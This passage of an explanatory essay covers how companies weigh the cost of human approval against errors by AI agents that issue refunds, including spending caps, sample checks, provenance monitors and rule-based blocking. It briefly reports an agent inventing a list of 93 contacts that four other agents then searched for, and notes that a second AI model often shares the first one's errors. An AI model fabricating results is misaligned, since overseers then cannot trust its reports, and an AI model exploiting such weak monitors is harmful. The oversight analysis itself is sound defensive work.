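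For money, the usual fix is a cumulative limit, such as a cap on total refunds per customer per month. Some companies also limit how long an agent can run unattended. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. For information, software can track which data went into each file. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, which detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of runs in which one agent carried out a harmful action fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

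The formula gives the same threshold whether errors occur independently or together. If the agent pays 1,000 refunds of $100 a day and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the shop loses about $2,000 a day and rarely more than $3,000. If the agent instead misreads the returns policy on one day in 50 and gets every refund wrong that day, the average loss is still $2,000 a day, but the bad day costs $100,000, which could bankrupt a small shop.

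A daily limit on an agent's total payments reduces this risk, as does the ability to restore an earlier state. Checking a small sample is also effective. A clerk who catches 80 per cent of errors and checks five refunds each morning would almost certainly notice if all of a day's refunds were wrong. Chatrath and colleagues let a company add a limit on its worst losses as well as on its average loss.

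A second AI model is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. They recommend using models with different origins but describe an experiment where this didn't prevent shared errors. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and four agents, built on models from more than one company, spent four days looking for it.

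Errors can also spread when one agent relies on another's unchecked work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a cost model. Without the effect, a company should review every action if a review costs less than the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and none if it costs more. When errors can spread, reviewing some actions can be best even if each one is fairly harmless. In an example with made-up numbers, the expected harm is about a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review roughly a fifth of actions. This is a reason to keep checking some of the refunds below the threshold.

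Nobody can put an exact price on a newspaper losing its readers' trust or an employee receiving condolences from a machine. But a leader can still use the formula in reverse, to find how large a harm would justify the cost of approval. Suppose each message an agent sends has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a customer's address to a stranger, and an approval costs $4 and catches 80 per cent of such mistakes. Letting the agent send messages without approval makes sense only if the leader values the harm from a leaked address at less than $5,000. She may find it easier to decide whether that figure is too low than to name one herself.

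If she thinks no figure would be right, she can prohibit the action or always leave it to a person. Lonkar argues for similar limits when testing a system, because an average can hide a serious weakness. A system that reads names and dates perfectly but confuses payments with receipts could score higher overall than one that is fairly good at everything. He requires a system to pass a separate test for each critical kind of error, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure.

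If the law required a person to approve every refund, the shop would have to comply even where the formula gives a lower expected cost for letting the agent act alone. On a $50 refund, this would raise the expected cost from $1 to $4.20. The shop can still use the formula to decide whether to use the agent at all. The agent would be worth using for refunds up to $500 if the clerk catches 80 per cent of errors, but only up to $200 if the clerk catches 50 per cent.

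So the company should apply its fixed rules before any calculation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks prohibited actions, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. The shop could prohibit illegal actions, put refunds with a small expected loss on the low-risk list, and leave the rest to its clerk, including any action nobody had thought of. The prohibited categories mustn't be too broad, though, or the software will block harmless actions.
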